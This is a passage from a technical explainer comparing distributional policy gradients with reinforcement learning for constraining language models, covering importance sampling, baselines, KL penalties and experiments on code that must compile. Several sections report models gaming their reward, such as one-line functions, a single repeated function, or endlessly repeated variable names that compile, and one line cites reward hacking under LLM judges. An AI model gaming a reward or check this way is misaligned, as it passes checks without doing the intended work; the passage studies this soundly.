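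Longer texts make the problem worse once π has moved away from the base model, because the weight contains the ratio a(x)/π(x), a product over all the tokens in the text. If the base model gives each token 5% more probability than π does, the ratio for a 100-token text is about 130.

How many samples are enough? According to Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, the answer in a fairly general setting is roughly

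exp( KL(target‖proposal) )

Roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) samples are necessary and sufficient for importance sampling, where p is the target and q is the proposal. When the target is a filtered version of the base model and the base model is the proposal, this equals 1/Z, the same number of draws that filtering needs on average. Importance sampling from a fixed base model therefore still needs many samples when the constraint is rarely satisfied. Replacing q with a proposal closer to the target reduces the number. A proposal 7 nats from the target needs about 1,100 samples, while one 3 nats away needs about 20. This fits the finding that the adaptive step helped most with the rarest words.

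These numbers are order-of-magnitude estimates. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) stresses that its theorems are more precise than the headline formula. The margin needed above the threshold depends on how widely the log weights spread around their mean. The rare-event theorem also applies to estimating Z, since a pass is a rare event.

With too few samples, the estimate of Z will probably be too low, because the batch is missing the few texts with large weights. Their absence also makes the sampled weights misleadingly even, so Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against using the variance of those weights to decide whether an estimate has converged. The test in the KL-adaptive algorithm has a similar weakness. If q never produces some kind of passing text, the algorithm estimates distances only to the rest of the target, and a model that neglects the missing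 kind can look closer to p than it is.

### Subtracting a baseline

Reinforcement learning has long had a remedy for noisy gradients, which is to subtract a constant, called a baseline, from every reward. The average update stays the same because

Σ π(x) ∇log π(x) = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0

Korbak and colleagues brought this into distributional policy gradients. The usual choice of baseline is the average reward, and the average of P/π is Z, so the weight becomes P(x)/π(x) − Z. Divided by Z, this is p(x)/π(x) − 1, as in the table for the four programs. In reinforcement learning the average reward shifts with every update and needs a fresh estimate each time. Z stays fixed, so every sample since the start of training can help to estimate it. (The average is not quite the best constant. The best one gives more weight to samples with large gradients, but practitioners rarely use it.)

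When the samples come from a proposal, the baseline for a text is Zπ(x)/q(x), and the weight becomes

( P(x) − Zπ(x) ) / q(x)

The average absolute value of these weights, divided by Z, is twice the total variation distance between p and π. The weights already computed for training therefore provide a second measure of progress.

Subtracting a baseline from the weights lets the model learn directly from failing texts. Without a baseline, these texts have zero weight and lose probability only when passing texts gain it. The baseline makes their weight negative, so training on a failing text lowers its probability. The baseline also removes noise at the end of training. When π equals p, every weight p/π is 1, so each sample would still move the parameters in its own direction. Subtracting the baseline makes every weight zero, and the parameters stop changing.

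Subtracting the baseline of 1 from the weights p/π always lowers their mean square by 1. For the model in the table, the mean square falls from 1.47 to 0.47. For a word that appears in one of every thousand samples at the start of training, it falls only from 1,000 to 999. The baseline therefore helps little with rare words in the first rounds, but its benefit should grow as the model approaches the target.

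Korbak and colleagues compared the KL-adaptive algorithm with and without a baseline on ten tasks using GPT-2. Six tasks had pointwise constraints, and the other four set how often some feature should appear. With the baseline, the models got closer to their targets, satisfied the constraints slightly better and trained more smoothly. Korbak and colleagues measured gradient variance on two of the tasks, and it was lower with the baseline on both.

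The baseline helped most with small batches. In the task that required the word "amazing", training at a batch size of 256 reached 50% after 1 million samples with the baseline, and never reached it without. At a batch size of 2,048, training with the baseline took 4 million samples to reach 50%. The smaller batches therefore used a quarter of the text, though they needed about 3,900 updates rather than about 1,950.

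A later experiment qualifies this result. In *disco*, Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) repeated the "amazing" task with batch sizes from 128 to 4,096, adjusting the number of updates so that every run used about 4.1 million samples. Models trained with small batches produced the word fairly often, but diverged so far from the target that they had evidently degenerated. The model trained with a batch size of 4,096 produced the word in 57% of texts and ended 1.47 nats from the target.

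Those two figures can be combined. If a share s of the model's texts pass the checker, then

KL(p‖π) = −log s + KL(p‖π_pass)

where π_pass is the distribution of the model's passing texts. With s = 0.57, the first term is 0.56 nats. The remaining 0.91 nats come from producing the wrong mix of texts that contain "amazing". Even in the best run, then, more than half of the remaining error was invisible in the share of texts with the word, and a run could improve on that share while moving away from the target. The time taken to reach 50% is therefore a weak measure of sample efficiency. The two experiments do not contradict each other outright, since the later paper states its update without a baseline, and Korbak and colleagues did find lower divergence with the baseline than without it.

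Sample counts are also hard to compare across papers because the reported frequency of the word varies. Khalifa and colleagues list it as one text in 1,000, although 4,600 of their million samples contained it, and Korbak and colleagues list it as one in 10,000. Z differs 46-fold between the highest and lowest of these frequencies, and so does the expected number of samples needed to find the first examples.

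### A public implementation

Naver's *disco*, an open-source Python toolkit introduced with the 2023 experiment, is available as the package `disco-generation` and works with language models in the Hugging Face format. The user writes the checker as a Python function and passes it to a method called `constrain`, along with the share of texts that should satisfy it, such as 1 for all of them or 0.5 for half. The method returns the target as an energy-based model. A `DPGTuner` then trains a model toward this target, or a `CDPGTuner` if there are many prompts. Other tuners minimise other divergences. During training, the toolkit logs the estimated forward KL for both π and q, and can also log the KL to the base model.

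Kruszewski and colleagues trained T5-small on 5,000 news articles to write summaries under a conditional constraint. Every summary had to name at least four people, places or other entities, all of which appeared in the article. On test articles, the share of named entities in the summaries that came from the source rose from 91% to 94%, and the share of the reference summaries' entities that the model included rose from 26% to 45%. ROUGE-L, a standard measure of overlap with the reference summaries, rose slightly from 0.257 to 0.268, so the constraint did not make the summaries worse by that measure.

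## What happened when the constraint was that code must compile?

Compilability is a convenient constraint for experiments because a program can check it exactly, without labeled data. Korbak and colleagues tested it in 2021 on a model that wrote Python functions from scratch, and in 2022 on one that completed a function from its first line. In both cases, distributional training raised the share of functions that compiled, with little change to their length or structure, while reinforcement learning produced functions that compiled but contained little real code. Both models were small, and the check covered only syntax.

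### Functions written from nothing

For the 2021 experiment, Korbak and colleagues collected 713,000 Python functions from GitHub that compiled and were shorter than 128 tokens. They trained a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) on most of them. At the start, 56% of the functions it wrote passed the syntax check. Python's generic "invalid syntax" error accounted for 30% of all samples, or about two thirds of the failures.

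They then trained this model further in three ways, each for 250 updates on batches of 2,048 functions. Two used REINFORCE with different rewards. One reward, b(x), is 1 if the function compiles and 0 otherwise. The other, P(x), is the base model's probability for the function if it compiles and 0 otherwise. The third method was the KL-adaptive distributional policy gradient.

Rewarding compilation alone raised the pass rate quickly, largely by making the functions shorter. Of the 14 functions that the paper prints from this model, 11 have a one-line body, such as `return self._series`. Every function that compiles earns the same reward, and short functions are more likely to compile because they have fewer lines that could contain an error. If each line had a 90% chance of being valid, a one-line body would compile 90% of the time and a five-line body 59% of the time.

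The short functions also distorted two standard measures of variety, one based on repeated tokens within a sample and the other on overlap between samples. By both measures, variety increased. But across 1,000 samples, this model used rare tokens much less than the base model did, which suggests that variety fell.

The reward P(x) looks like an improvement, because it also takes account of how plausible the base model finds each function. For a while it changed little. Then the pass rate jumped to 100%, because the model had begun to write one function and nothing else:

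`def set_OwnerId(self,OwnerId): self.add_query_param('OwnerId',OwnerId)`

This follows from the objective, because the average reward, Σ π(x)P(x), is a weighted average of the scores and is highest when all the weight is on the highest score. In the four-program example, A has a score of 0.4 and B a score of 0.1. A model that matches the target writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. A model that writes only A has an average reward of 0.40. Maximising P(x) therefore moves the model away from p, even though p is P divided by a constant.

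Real functions have very unequal scores P(x). If the base model gives every token a probability of one half, a 20-token function scores about a billion times as much as a 50-token one, which favours short boilerplate. A distributional policy gradient removes this advantage by dividing P(x) by the probability of drawing x.

Despite its perfect score, the model had not mastered Python's syntax. When Korbak and colleagues gave it the start of a function to complete, such as `def fit`, it wrote varied code again, and some of it failed to compile.

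The distributional policy gradient was the only one of the three methods that steadily raised the pass rate while moving closer to the target. It kept the base model's variety. The functions became only slightly shorter, and their syntax trees (the parsed structure of the code, a rough gauge of complexity) only slightly smaller. The paper plots the pass rate during training but gives no final figure for this method, so the gain is hard to compare with later work.

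Some shortening is correct. Suppose half of the base model's functions are short and compile 80% of the time, and the other half are long and compile 32% of the time, which gives the overall rate of 56%. Short functions then make up 71% of those that compile. The paper compares lengths with those of all the base model's functions, but a fair comparison would use only the ones that compile.

The trained model also predicted held-out functions slightly better than the base model. Korbak and colleagues conjecture that the training signal from compilability helped the model fit its original data. The definition of the target also implies that a model close to it should improve slightly. Every held-out function compiles, so its probability under the target is a(x)/Z, or about 1.8 times its probability under the base model. For a 60-token function, that lowers perplexity by about 1%.

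The experiment didn't test the simplest alternative, filtering the base model's output. The distributional run drew about 512,000 functions. At a pass rate of 56%, the same number of draws from the base model would have given about 287,000 exact samples from the target, a large training set for ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The experiment shows that the distributional method beats two crude rewards, but not whether it beats filtering followed by fine-tuning. It also didn't include reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which the 2022 experiment added.

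Passing the compilation check is weak evidence that code works. For example, the distributional model generated a function called `expand` that begins with `value.strip()` but never defines `value`. The syntax is valid, so Python would raise an error only when someone called the function.

### Functions completed from a signature

In practice a programmer wants a particular function, so the model has to respond to a prompt. For the 2022 experiment, Korbak and colleagues used CDPG, the conditional version of the algorithm, to train GPT-Neo 125M, a general-purpose language model whose training data included 85 GiB of code from GitHub. As prompts, they used the signatures of 5,000 Python functions (the first line, with the function's name and parameters) for training and another 5,000 for testing. They did not use the functions' real bodies in either stage.

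The checker used the same Python library function as before. It examined the signature and body together, after removing anything the model had written past the end of the function. The paper's main text defines the checker as returning 1 when Python raises an exception. This is evidently a slip, because the appendix gives the opposite definition and the results make sense only with that one.

The share of functions that compile rose from about 40% to about 65%. The functions stayed about as long as the base model's, with about as many syntax-tree nodes, so the gain did not come from writing less. Training used about two million sampled functions and took five days on two GPUs. Some of the remaining errors are elementary. In one printed sample, the whole body is `from PIL import *`, a form of import that Python doesn't allow inside a function, and another sample opens a docstring and never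 closes it.

Estimating a separate partition function for each prompt mattered less here than in summarisation. Using one constant for all signatures gave nearly the same result. Korbak and colleagues attribute this to pass rates, which vary less between signatures than between news articles.

Plain reinforcement learning shortened the functions again. With a KL penalty, it failed by producing long, repetitive variable names. Given the signature `def __init__(self):`, the model wrote a single name that repeated "headers" over and over, joined by underscores, and in other samples it did the same with "children" and "items". Python treats a name of any length as one unit, so this compiles, and the functions became longer while their syntax trees shrank. The penalty probably did little to prevent this. Once a word has appeared ten times in a row, most language models assign a high probability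 to an eleventh, so the repetition moves the model only a small distance from the base model per token.

The penalty also looks loosely set. The algorithm adjusted its weight during training to aim for a KL of 6 nats to the base model. If every signature had a pass rate of 40%, the least KL needed to compile every time would be −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92 nats, and uneven pass rates would raise this figure somewhat. A model that always compiled at a distance of 6 nats would thus be about 5 nats from the target. In the translation task, however, the model barely changed under the same setting. The degenerate code is good evidence against this configuration, but weaker evidence against KL penalties in general.

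Korbak and colleagues also tried a stricter constraint, that a function should contain no violations of PEP 8, Python's official style guide. The base model averaged about four violations per function. CDPG lowered this average and, as a side effect, raised the compilation rate, since many style violations are also compilation errors.

For some of these prompts, however, the constraint appears impossible to satisfy. PEP 8 calls for a space after a comma, and the signatures in these prompts don't have one, as in `def __init__(self,* args,** kwargs):`. The paper prints 15 functions for this signature, three from each of five models, and all 15 fail the check. If the signature alone is enough to fail the check, Z is zero for that prompt and the target distribution does not exist. The paper reports the average number of violations rather than the share of functions with no violations, so it is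 unclear how often this happens.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) repeated the compilability experiment in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, using the same model and function signatures from the same dataset. They generalised the algorithm to minimise other divergences as well as the forward KL. Training again raised the share of functions that compile and also reduced style violations. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence brought the model closer to the target than minimising the forward KL did.

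The appendix that describes this plots the rates but doesn't give the numbers. The results still suggest that the earlier gain did not depend on one set of training choices, because the learning rate was about 70 times higher than in 2022. But the two teams overlap, so the replication is not independent. The listed batch size was also much smaller, 258 compared with 2,048, and small batches particularly hurt the forward KL because its weights are the noisiest. In a separate test on a word constraint, Go and colleagues found that the forward KL still lagged with batches of 2,048.

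### CompCoder

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reached much higher compilation rates with a different method in *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*. Their system, CompCoder, starts from CodeGPT, a version of GPT-2 further trained on code. In the main task, it completed the last 25 tokens of Python functions 64 to 96 tokens long. The checker used the same Python library function as Korbak and colleagues did.

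CompCoder trains a code generator using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for code that compiles, −1 for code that doesn't, and a KL penalty. It also trains a small classifier, which shares the generator's network, to predict whether code will compile. Training the two together improves the generator itself. At test time, the system also generates five candidates and outputs the one most likely to compile according to the classifier.

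| Method | Task | Compiled before | Compiled after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDPG | Whole body from a signature | about 40% | about 65% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Last 25 tokens of a function | 46.8% | 76.5% |
| The same, with classifier training | Last 25 tokens of a function | 46.8% | 83.1% |
| Full CompCoder, choosing among five candidates | Last 25 tokens of a function | 46.8% | 94.5% |

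The last row is not a fair comparison with the first because it uses five attempts. Even with no extra training, if five samples were independent and each had a 46.8% chance of compiling, at least one would compile about 96% of the time. The real figure would be lower because some prompts are harder than others and the candidates resemble one another. Anyone with enough compute to generate five candidates also has enough to run the syntax checker on them, and so doesn't need a classifier to predict the result.

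The second row is closer to a like-for-like comparison, though the tasks differ. It also complicates the result of the 2022 experiment, because here reinforcement learning with a KL penalty did not produce gibberish. Wang and colleagues measured how closely each completion resembled the code a person wrote there (edit similarity), and the score stayed at about 64 to 65 out of 100 throughout.

They had anticipated some ways to cheat. A string of blanks compiles, and so does valid code with nothing added, so they set a minimum length and counted blank outputs as failures. The minimum length rules out the shortcut that plain reinforcement learning took in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. The prompt also helps, since it already contains most of the function.

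On longer completions, of up to 45 tokens, CompCoder still raised the compilation rate by 33 to 50 percentage points. When the task was to write a whole function from an English description, the rate rose from 70.3% to 96.2%. The paper doesn't measure variety. Edit similarity would have fallen if the model gave the same stock answer to every prompt, but not if it gave only one answer to each prompt where the original model gave many. CompCoder therefore shows that other methods can reach a high compilation rate, but not how much of the base model's distribution they preserve.

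### How often does generated code fail now?

Language models have become much better at code since 2022, but some of their programs still fail to compile. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) examined programs by seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B, and found 52,669 that did not compile. The models attempted 1,651 programming-contest problems in four languages, with two styles of prompt. Five solutions for each combination of model, problem, language and prompt style makes about 460,000 first attempts, so at most around 11% failed to compile. The same calculation gives upper limits of about 6% for Java, 9% for C++, 11% for C and 20% for Rust, whose compiler is unusually strict. Common mistakes included undeclared variables, missing imports and mismatched types.

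Somewhat stronger models also produce compile errors. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) evaluated models on competitive programming. Wrong answers were the most common failure overall, but for several models, notably OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, compile errors came second or were nearly as common as wrong answers. Some of these errors occurred because the model returned no code. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the figures are better treated as an upper bound for current systems than as an estimate.

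Some compile failures come from the test rather than the model's code. Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, sorted the failures of three small models that were repairing security flaws in C code. About 64% came from the test, mostly because the code depended on parts of a project that the compiler had not received. Malformed C accounted for only 18% to 19%. The share due to the test was almost the same for a model with 350 million parameters as for one with 6.7 billion, so the compilation rate in that benchmark is a poor measure of the model. Using such a checker as a training signal would assign zero probability to many good programs.

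Syntax is also a smaller part of the problem than the early experiments might suggest. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) tested the effect of giving a model access to a compiler. Without one, about a third of all errors were syntax errors, and others included undefined references and code in the wrong programming language. In the TypeScript tests by Mündler, He and colleagues, type errors outnumbered syntax errors by about fifteen to one. The checker in the Python experiments would have missed nearly all of those type errors. A distributional policy gradient could use a full compiler with type checking instead, but none of the experiments described here did.

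A simpler remedy now is to show the model the error message and let it try again. In *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), the benchmark from which the contest problems came, up to two rounds of feedback consistently raised the share of correct programs. When a system can make extra attempts, training a model to write code that compiles on the first try matters less than it did in 2021. Such training is most useful when a user is waiting for a single quick completion.

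## How does this differ from reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning and distributional training have almost the same update, but they differ in how they weight the sampled texts and in which distributions they converge to. When the reward is a checker and there is no KL penalty, reinforcement learning can converge to many different distributions. Adding the penalty leaves exactly one, which is an energy-based model.

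### Reward alone

If the reward is graded and one text scores highest, the model maximizes its average reward by writing only that text. Korbak and colleagues, in their paper on Bayesian inference, call this distribution collapse and distinguish it from the more familiar problems of poor exploration and a flawed reward. Better exploration would not prevent it, because an algorithm that tried every text would still settle on the highest-scoring one. A better reward would not prevent it either, because even a perfect measure of human preferences has a maximum.

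With a yes-or-no reward, every distribution over passing texts earns the maximum average reward of 1, so which one the model learns depends on the details of training. In the four-program example, when the model produces A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, the average reward is 0.7. After subtracting this average as a baseline, reinforcement learning gives each sample of A or B a weight of +0.3 and each sample of C or D −0.7. The distributional policy gradient gave A a weight of +0.33 and B +1.00.

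Each sample has equal weight, so the update favours A, which turns up six times as often as B. If the model again consists of four adjustable scores, one average update with a learning rate of 1 changes the probabilities to about 0.66, 0.095, 0.16 and 0.086. B has become rarer even though it always compiles. The ratio of A to B also drifted at first in distributional training, but later updates brought it back, whereas nothing corrects it here. If training starts from the base model and takes very small steps, A goes from 4 times as likely as B to about 14 times as likely when 90% of the output compiles, and to about 67 times when 99% does. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same behaviour in a theoretical model of reasoning, where a policy trained without a KL term collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start.

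Training on the same reward with a different algorithm can lead to a different distribution. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (Tan and Hong, 2025) analyses the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes rather than how much the parameters change. If the penalty in their solution shrinks to zero, the model at time t is proportional to a(x)exp(t r(x)). The probability of every passing text is then multiplied by the same factor, so A stays exactly four times as likely as B, and the model approaches the filter target as training continues.

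Real language models follow neither idealised path. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own current samples tends toward solutions close to the base model in KL, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. The filter target is the closest solution, but a model that writes only A is just 0.22 nats further from the base model, so a model could still lose B even with a fairly strong tendency toward close solutions.

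### What the KL penalty adds

The penalised objective subtracts β times the KL to the base model from the average reward:

J(π) = Σ π(x) [ r(x) − β log( π(x)/a(x) ) ]

To find its maximum, write the reward-tilted target as p_β(x) = a(x)exp(r(x)/β)/Z_β, where Z_β is the sum that normalises it. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β log( p_β(x)/a(x) ) + β log Z_β

Putting this into the objective cancels the base model:

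J(π) = β log Z_β − β KL(π‖p_β)

The first term does not depend on π, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the reward-tilted target, and the best possible model is the target itself. Korbak and colleagues proved this in their paper on distribution matching. They note that an earlier paper on learning from human feedback had mentioned the optimal policy without deriving it.

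The equation also gives a way to compare trained models that share the same reward and β. If β is 0.1, a model whose J is 0.02 higher than another's is 0.2 nats closer to the target, whatever the value of Z_β. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends reward minus KL as an evaluation metric for this reason.

One step needs more care. The penalised reward contains log π(x), so like the pseudo-reward P/π it changes whenever the model does. Korbak and colleagues call such rewards parametric. The gradient of the average has a second term here too, but for the KL penalty it vanishes:

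Σ π(x) ∇[ r(x) − β log( π(x)/a(x) ) ] = −β Σ π(x) ∇log π(x) = 0

by the identity that justifies baselines. A standard policy gradient algorithm can therefore treat the penalised reward as a fixed number at each update and still climb J. So reinforcement learning with a KL penalty really does maximise its reward, whereas for P/π the second term cancels the first.

If a program computes log(π(x)/a(x)) on the sampled texts, adds it to the loss and differentiates it directly, it computes only the term that averages to zero. The penalty then adds noise to the gradient without keeping π close to a. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) examined several loss functions in use that do not produce the intended gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that implementations with biased gradients could make training unstable or cause it to collapse, while unbiased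 ones gave models that performed better on both the training task and other tasks. Researchers who report a KL penalty may therefore have trained a model toward something other than the target in the theorem.

### What β does

With a checker as the reward, exp(r/β) is e^(1/β) for passing texts and 1 for failing ones. The share of passing texts in the target is therefore

s = Z e^(1/β) / ( Z e^(1/β) + 1 − Z )

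where Z is still the base model's pass rate. The table applies this to the Python model that passed 56% of the time and to the translation model that passed 0.6% of the time, treating the latter as if every prompt had the same pass rate.

| β | Factor gained by passing texts | Passing share, Z = 0.56 | Passing share, Z = 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 78% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 90% | 4.3% |
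| 0.2 | 148 | 99.5% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.996% | 99% |

Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 makes almost no difference to the first model but changes the second greatly. A model that answers prompts has a different Z for each prompt, so with a single β, the optimal policy complies almost perfectly on easy prompts but may fail mostly on hard ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a KL penalty on the whole policy, in either direction of the divergence, always keeps the optimum below 100% compliance, though by the formula above the gap is negligible at small β.

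β doesn't change the relative probabilities of passing texts, since they are all multiplied by the same factor. As β approaches zero, the probability of failing texts also goes to zero, and the reward-tilted target becomes the filter target. At β = 0, every distribution over passing texts is optimal again, so in principle any penalty, however small, is enough to make the optimum unique.

A small penalty favors the filter target only slightly. For the four programs at β = 0.001, the objective value is about 0.9993 for the filter target and about 0.9991 for a model that writes only A. Noise in the sampled rewards can easily hide this difference, and the training dynamics then matter almost as much as they did without a penalty.

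When rewards are graded, β sets an exchange rate between reward and prior probability. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, express this as

log( p_β(x)/p_β(y) ) = log( a(x)/a(y) ) + ( r(x) − r(y) )/β

In one example, one kind of output receives a reward of 0.75 and another receives 1.0, but the base model makes the first about 6.7 times as likely. The formula predicts that the preference will switch at β ≈ 0.13, and in simulation the first kind was still ahead at 0.15 and behind at 0.10. At β = 0.001, a value described as common, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the higher-reward text about 10^43 times as likely as another text with the same probability under the base model. The target then concentrates on the highest reward almost as sharply as it would without a penalty, and a perfect optimiser would reproduce that.

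According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first work to train language models on human feedback adjusted β during training. It set a desired KL to the base model, and a controller raised β when the model strayed too far and lowered it when the model stayed too close. Each adjustment also changed the target distribution p_β. For a checker, β has a clear meaning, despite Korbak and colleagues' complaint that it lacks one, because a designer who knows Z can solve the formula for the β that gives a desired passing share.

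Tan and Hong also show that if training moves only along the family of reward-tilted targets, the forward KL from the final target to the current model equals the KL between two Bernoulli distributions, one with the final pass rate and the other with the current one. The pass rate alone would then measure how far training still has to go. This result depends on the assumption about training, which guarantees that the relative probabilities of passing texts never change. In the "amazing" experiment with *disco*, an error in these relative probabilities accounted for more than half of the remaining KL.

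### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

The equivalence led Korbak, Perez and Buckley to reinterpret the whole procedure as Bayesian inference, which multiplies a prior distribution by how well each possibility explains some evidence, then normalises the result to get a posterior. The filter target fits this description literally, with the base model as the prior, the fact that the text passed as the evidence, and p as the posterior. For a graded reward, exp(r/β) takes the place of the evidence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is then a case of variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest distribution a trainable model can represent.

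On this reading, the penalty does more than keep the text fluent, because without it there would be no posterior to approximate. Filtering can also be read as a way to sample from that posterior without training.

Korbak and colleagues then use what they call a double dissociation, which means removing each part of a method in turn to find the part that makes it work. Reinforcement learning makes models degenerate without divergence minimisation, but divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning, as in distributional policy gradients. They conclude that divergence minimisation must account for the success of the combination, and that reinforcement learning is a poor formal framework for fine-tuning language models.

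The conclusion depends on wanting a model with varied outputs. For someone who needs only one proof of a theorem, a model that always gave the best answer would be perfect. Korbak and colleagues concede something like this for translation and summarisation, where users may care only about one good output, but they argue that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is and that people can often get better answers by combining several samples. These are good reasons to want variety, but they don't show that it should match the base model's. A designer who wants different answers could also reward difference directly, as the group rewards for language shares did.

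The Bayesian reading also leaves β unexplained, because neither the prior nor the reward determines how strongly the evidence should count. Its proponents acknowledge that it gives little guidance on such settings. They also note that it doesn't explain why, during training on human feedback, average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. With a strict checker, the problem of choosing β disappears because each text either passes or fails.

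O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu's *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* raises a different objection to the wider programme of treating reinforcement learning as inference. An agent that doesn't know its environment must consider how its actions affect what it will observe later, and one popular form of the framework mishandles this. The objection has little force when a compiler scores one finished program, because discovering more about the compiler's rules would not change the target. It matters more for an agent that acts over many steps and learns about its environment as it goes.

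### Training without the penalty

The first half of the double dissociation does not hold in general. *DAPO* (2025), an open reinforcement learning system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the KL term on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning may need to move far from where it started. Its model, trained from Qwen2.5-32B with a reward for correct final answers, scored 50 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 47 for DeepSeek's run on the same base model, and needed half as many training steps. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) also lists a KL coefficient of 0. The RLHF Book presents as healthy a run with OLMo-2-7B in which β was 0 and the KL to the base model rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept climbing.

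The checkers probably explain part of the contrast with the earlier failures. A text that repeats one word can meet a requirement to include that word, and a one-line function can compile. It is much harder to reach the right answer to a competition problem with degenerate text, so the reward itself preserves some of the coherence that the KL penalty was meant to preserve.

Collapse still occurred without the penalty. In the first *DAPO* runs, entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's choices are) fell quickly, and some groups of sampled answers were nearly identical. *DAPO* attributes this partly to clipping, a common safeguard that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1. Raising the upper limit to 28% kept entropy higher.

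Clipping limits how far each update moves the model from its previous version, so many small updates can still take it far from the base model. It also defines no target distribution. A defender of the Bayesian reading could still call clipping an implicit KL penalty, but if any limit on update size counts as divergence minimisation, the claim that fine-tuning needs divergence minimisation becomes almost impossible to refute.

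Other runs did need the penalty. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, removing it made entropy collapse and the reward eventually crash. The generation and training software also computed increasingly different probabilities for the same texts, so at least part of the failure was numerical. *ReToolSQL* (2026) compared no penalty with a schedule that started at β = 0.005 and reached zero after 80 steps. With the schedule, accuracy was about 2% better and entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20, compared with 0.10 without the penalty. Both runs had the same final objective because β was zero by the end, so the early penalty must have helped by keeping the search broad, not by defining where it should end. The penalty also does not fix a faulty reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reported similar reward hacking at every penalty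 weight it tried.

These successes show that reinforcement learning without a penalty can produce accurate models, but not that it preserves the base model's distribution. A model that produced only one correct solution to each problem would get full marks on AIME. Reasoning models often do lose variety in training, so a narrower version of the argument still holds: maximising reward gives no reason to expect the base model's distribution to be preserved.

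Even where distributional policy gradients keep their advantage in avoiding forgetting, the divergence may not be the cause. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) attributes reinforcement learning's resistance to forgetting old skills mainly to its use of fresh samples from the model being trained, rather than to choices such as the KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning caused much less forgetting when its training data came from the current model at every epoch. Distributional policy gradients also train on samples from a recent copy of the model, so their good results in the early experiments could be due to either the divergence or the fresh samples.

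### The remaining differences

Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a special case of distribution matching, which he calls strictly more general. The gap is smaller than this suggests as far as targets are concerned. Given any target p = P/Z that leaves some probability on everything the base model can write, one can set

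r(x) = β log( P(x)/a(x) )

and the reward-tilted target is then exactly p. A filter target would require a reward of minus infinity for failing texts, but a large finite penalty comes as close as anyone likes. What distributional methods add is that somebody must write P down first. A designer who starts from a reward and picks β by trial and error also has a target, but may never have looked at it.

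*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar remedy from within reinforcement learning. It argues that maximising average reward pushes the policy toward collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. The paper divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces that outcome. This is the pseudo-reward P/π with P equal to the reward, and it leads the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards, with no base model involved.

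The other difference is the divergence. From the proof above, the penalised reward for a text equals β log(p_β(x)/π(x)) plus a constant that the baseline removes. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty therefore weights each sample by the logarithm of the ratio between target and model, while a distributional policy gradient uses the ratio itself. For the four programs, the weights after subtracting baselines are:

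| Program | Model π | Reward alone | With KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | +0.30 | +0.27 | +0.33 |
| B | 0.10 | +0.30 | +0.31 | +1.00 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.70 | −0.65 | −1.00 |
| D | 0.10 | −0.70 | −0.62 | −1.00 |

The penalty does favour B over A, but only slightly.

Reversing the KL penalty does not turn reinforcement learning into a distributional policy gradient method. GX-Chen and colleagues show that replacing KL(π‖a) with KL(a‖π) changes the target to βa(x)/(Λ − r(x)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and that the resulting gradient is not the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. In the example with four programs and β = 0.1, the target gives programs that fail to compile a total probability of 0.005% with the usual penalty and 4.8% with the reversed penalty. They add that GRPO may have estimated the reversed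 penalty by accident.

If both methods have the same target and the model is already close to it, they barely differ. This is because log u is approximately u − 1 when u, the ratio of a text's target probability to its probability under the model, is near 1. The methods differ much more when the model is far from the target. A text that the model produces at a thousandth of its target probability has a ratio of 1,000 but a logarithm of only 6.9. The distributional update therefore gives much more weight to each such text it samples, but its gradients are noisier. The logarithm, in turn, sets no fixed limit on the penalty for texts that the target almost excludes.

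## Does the choice of divergence decide how much variety survives?

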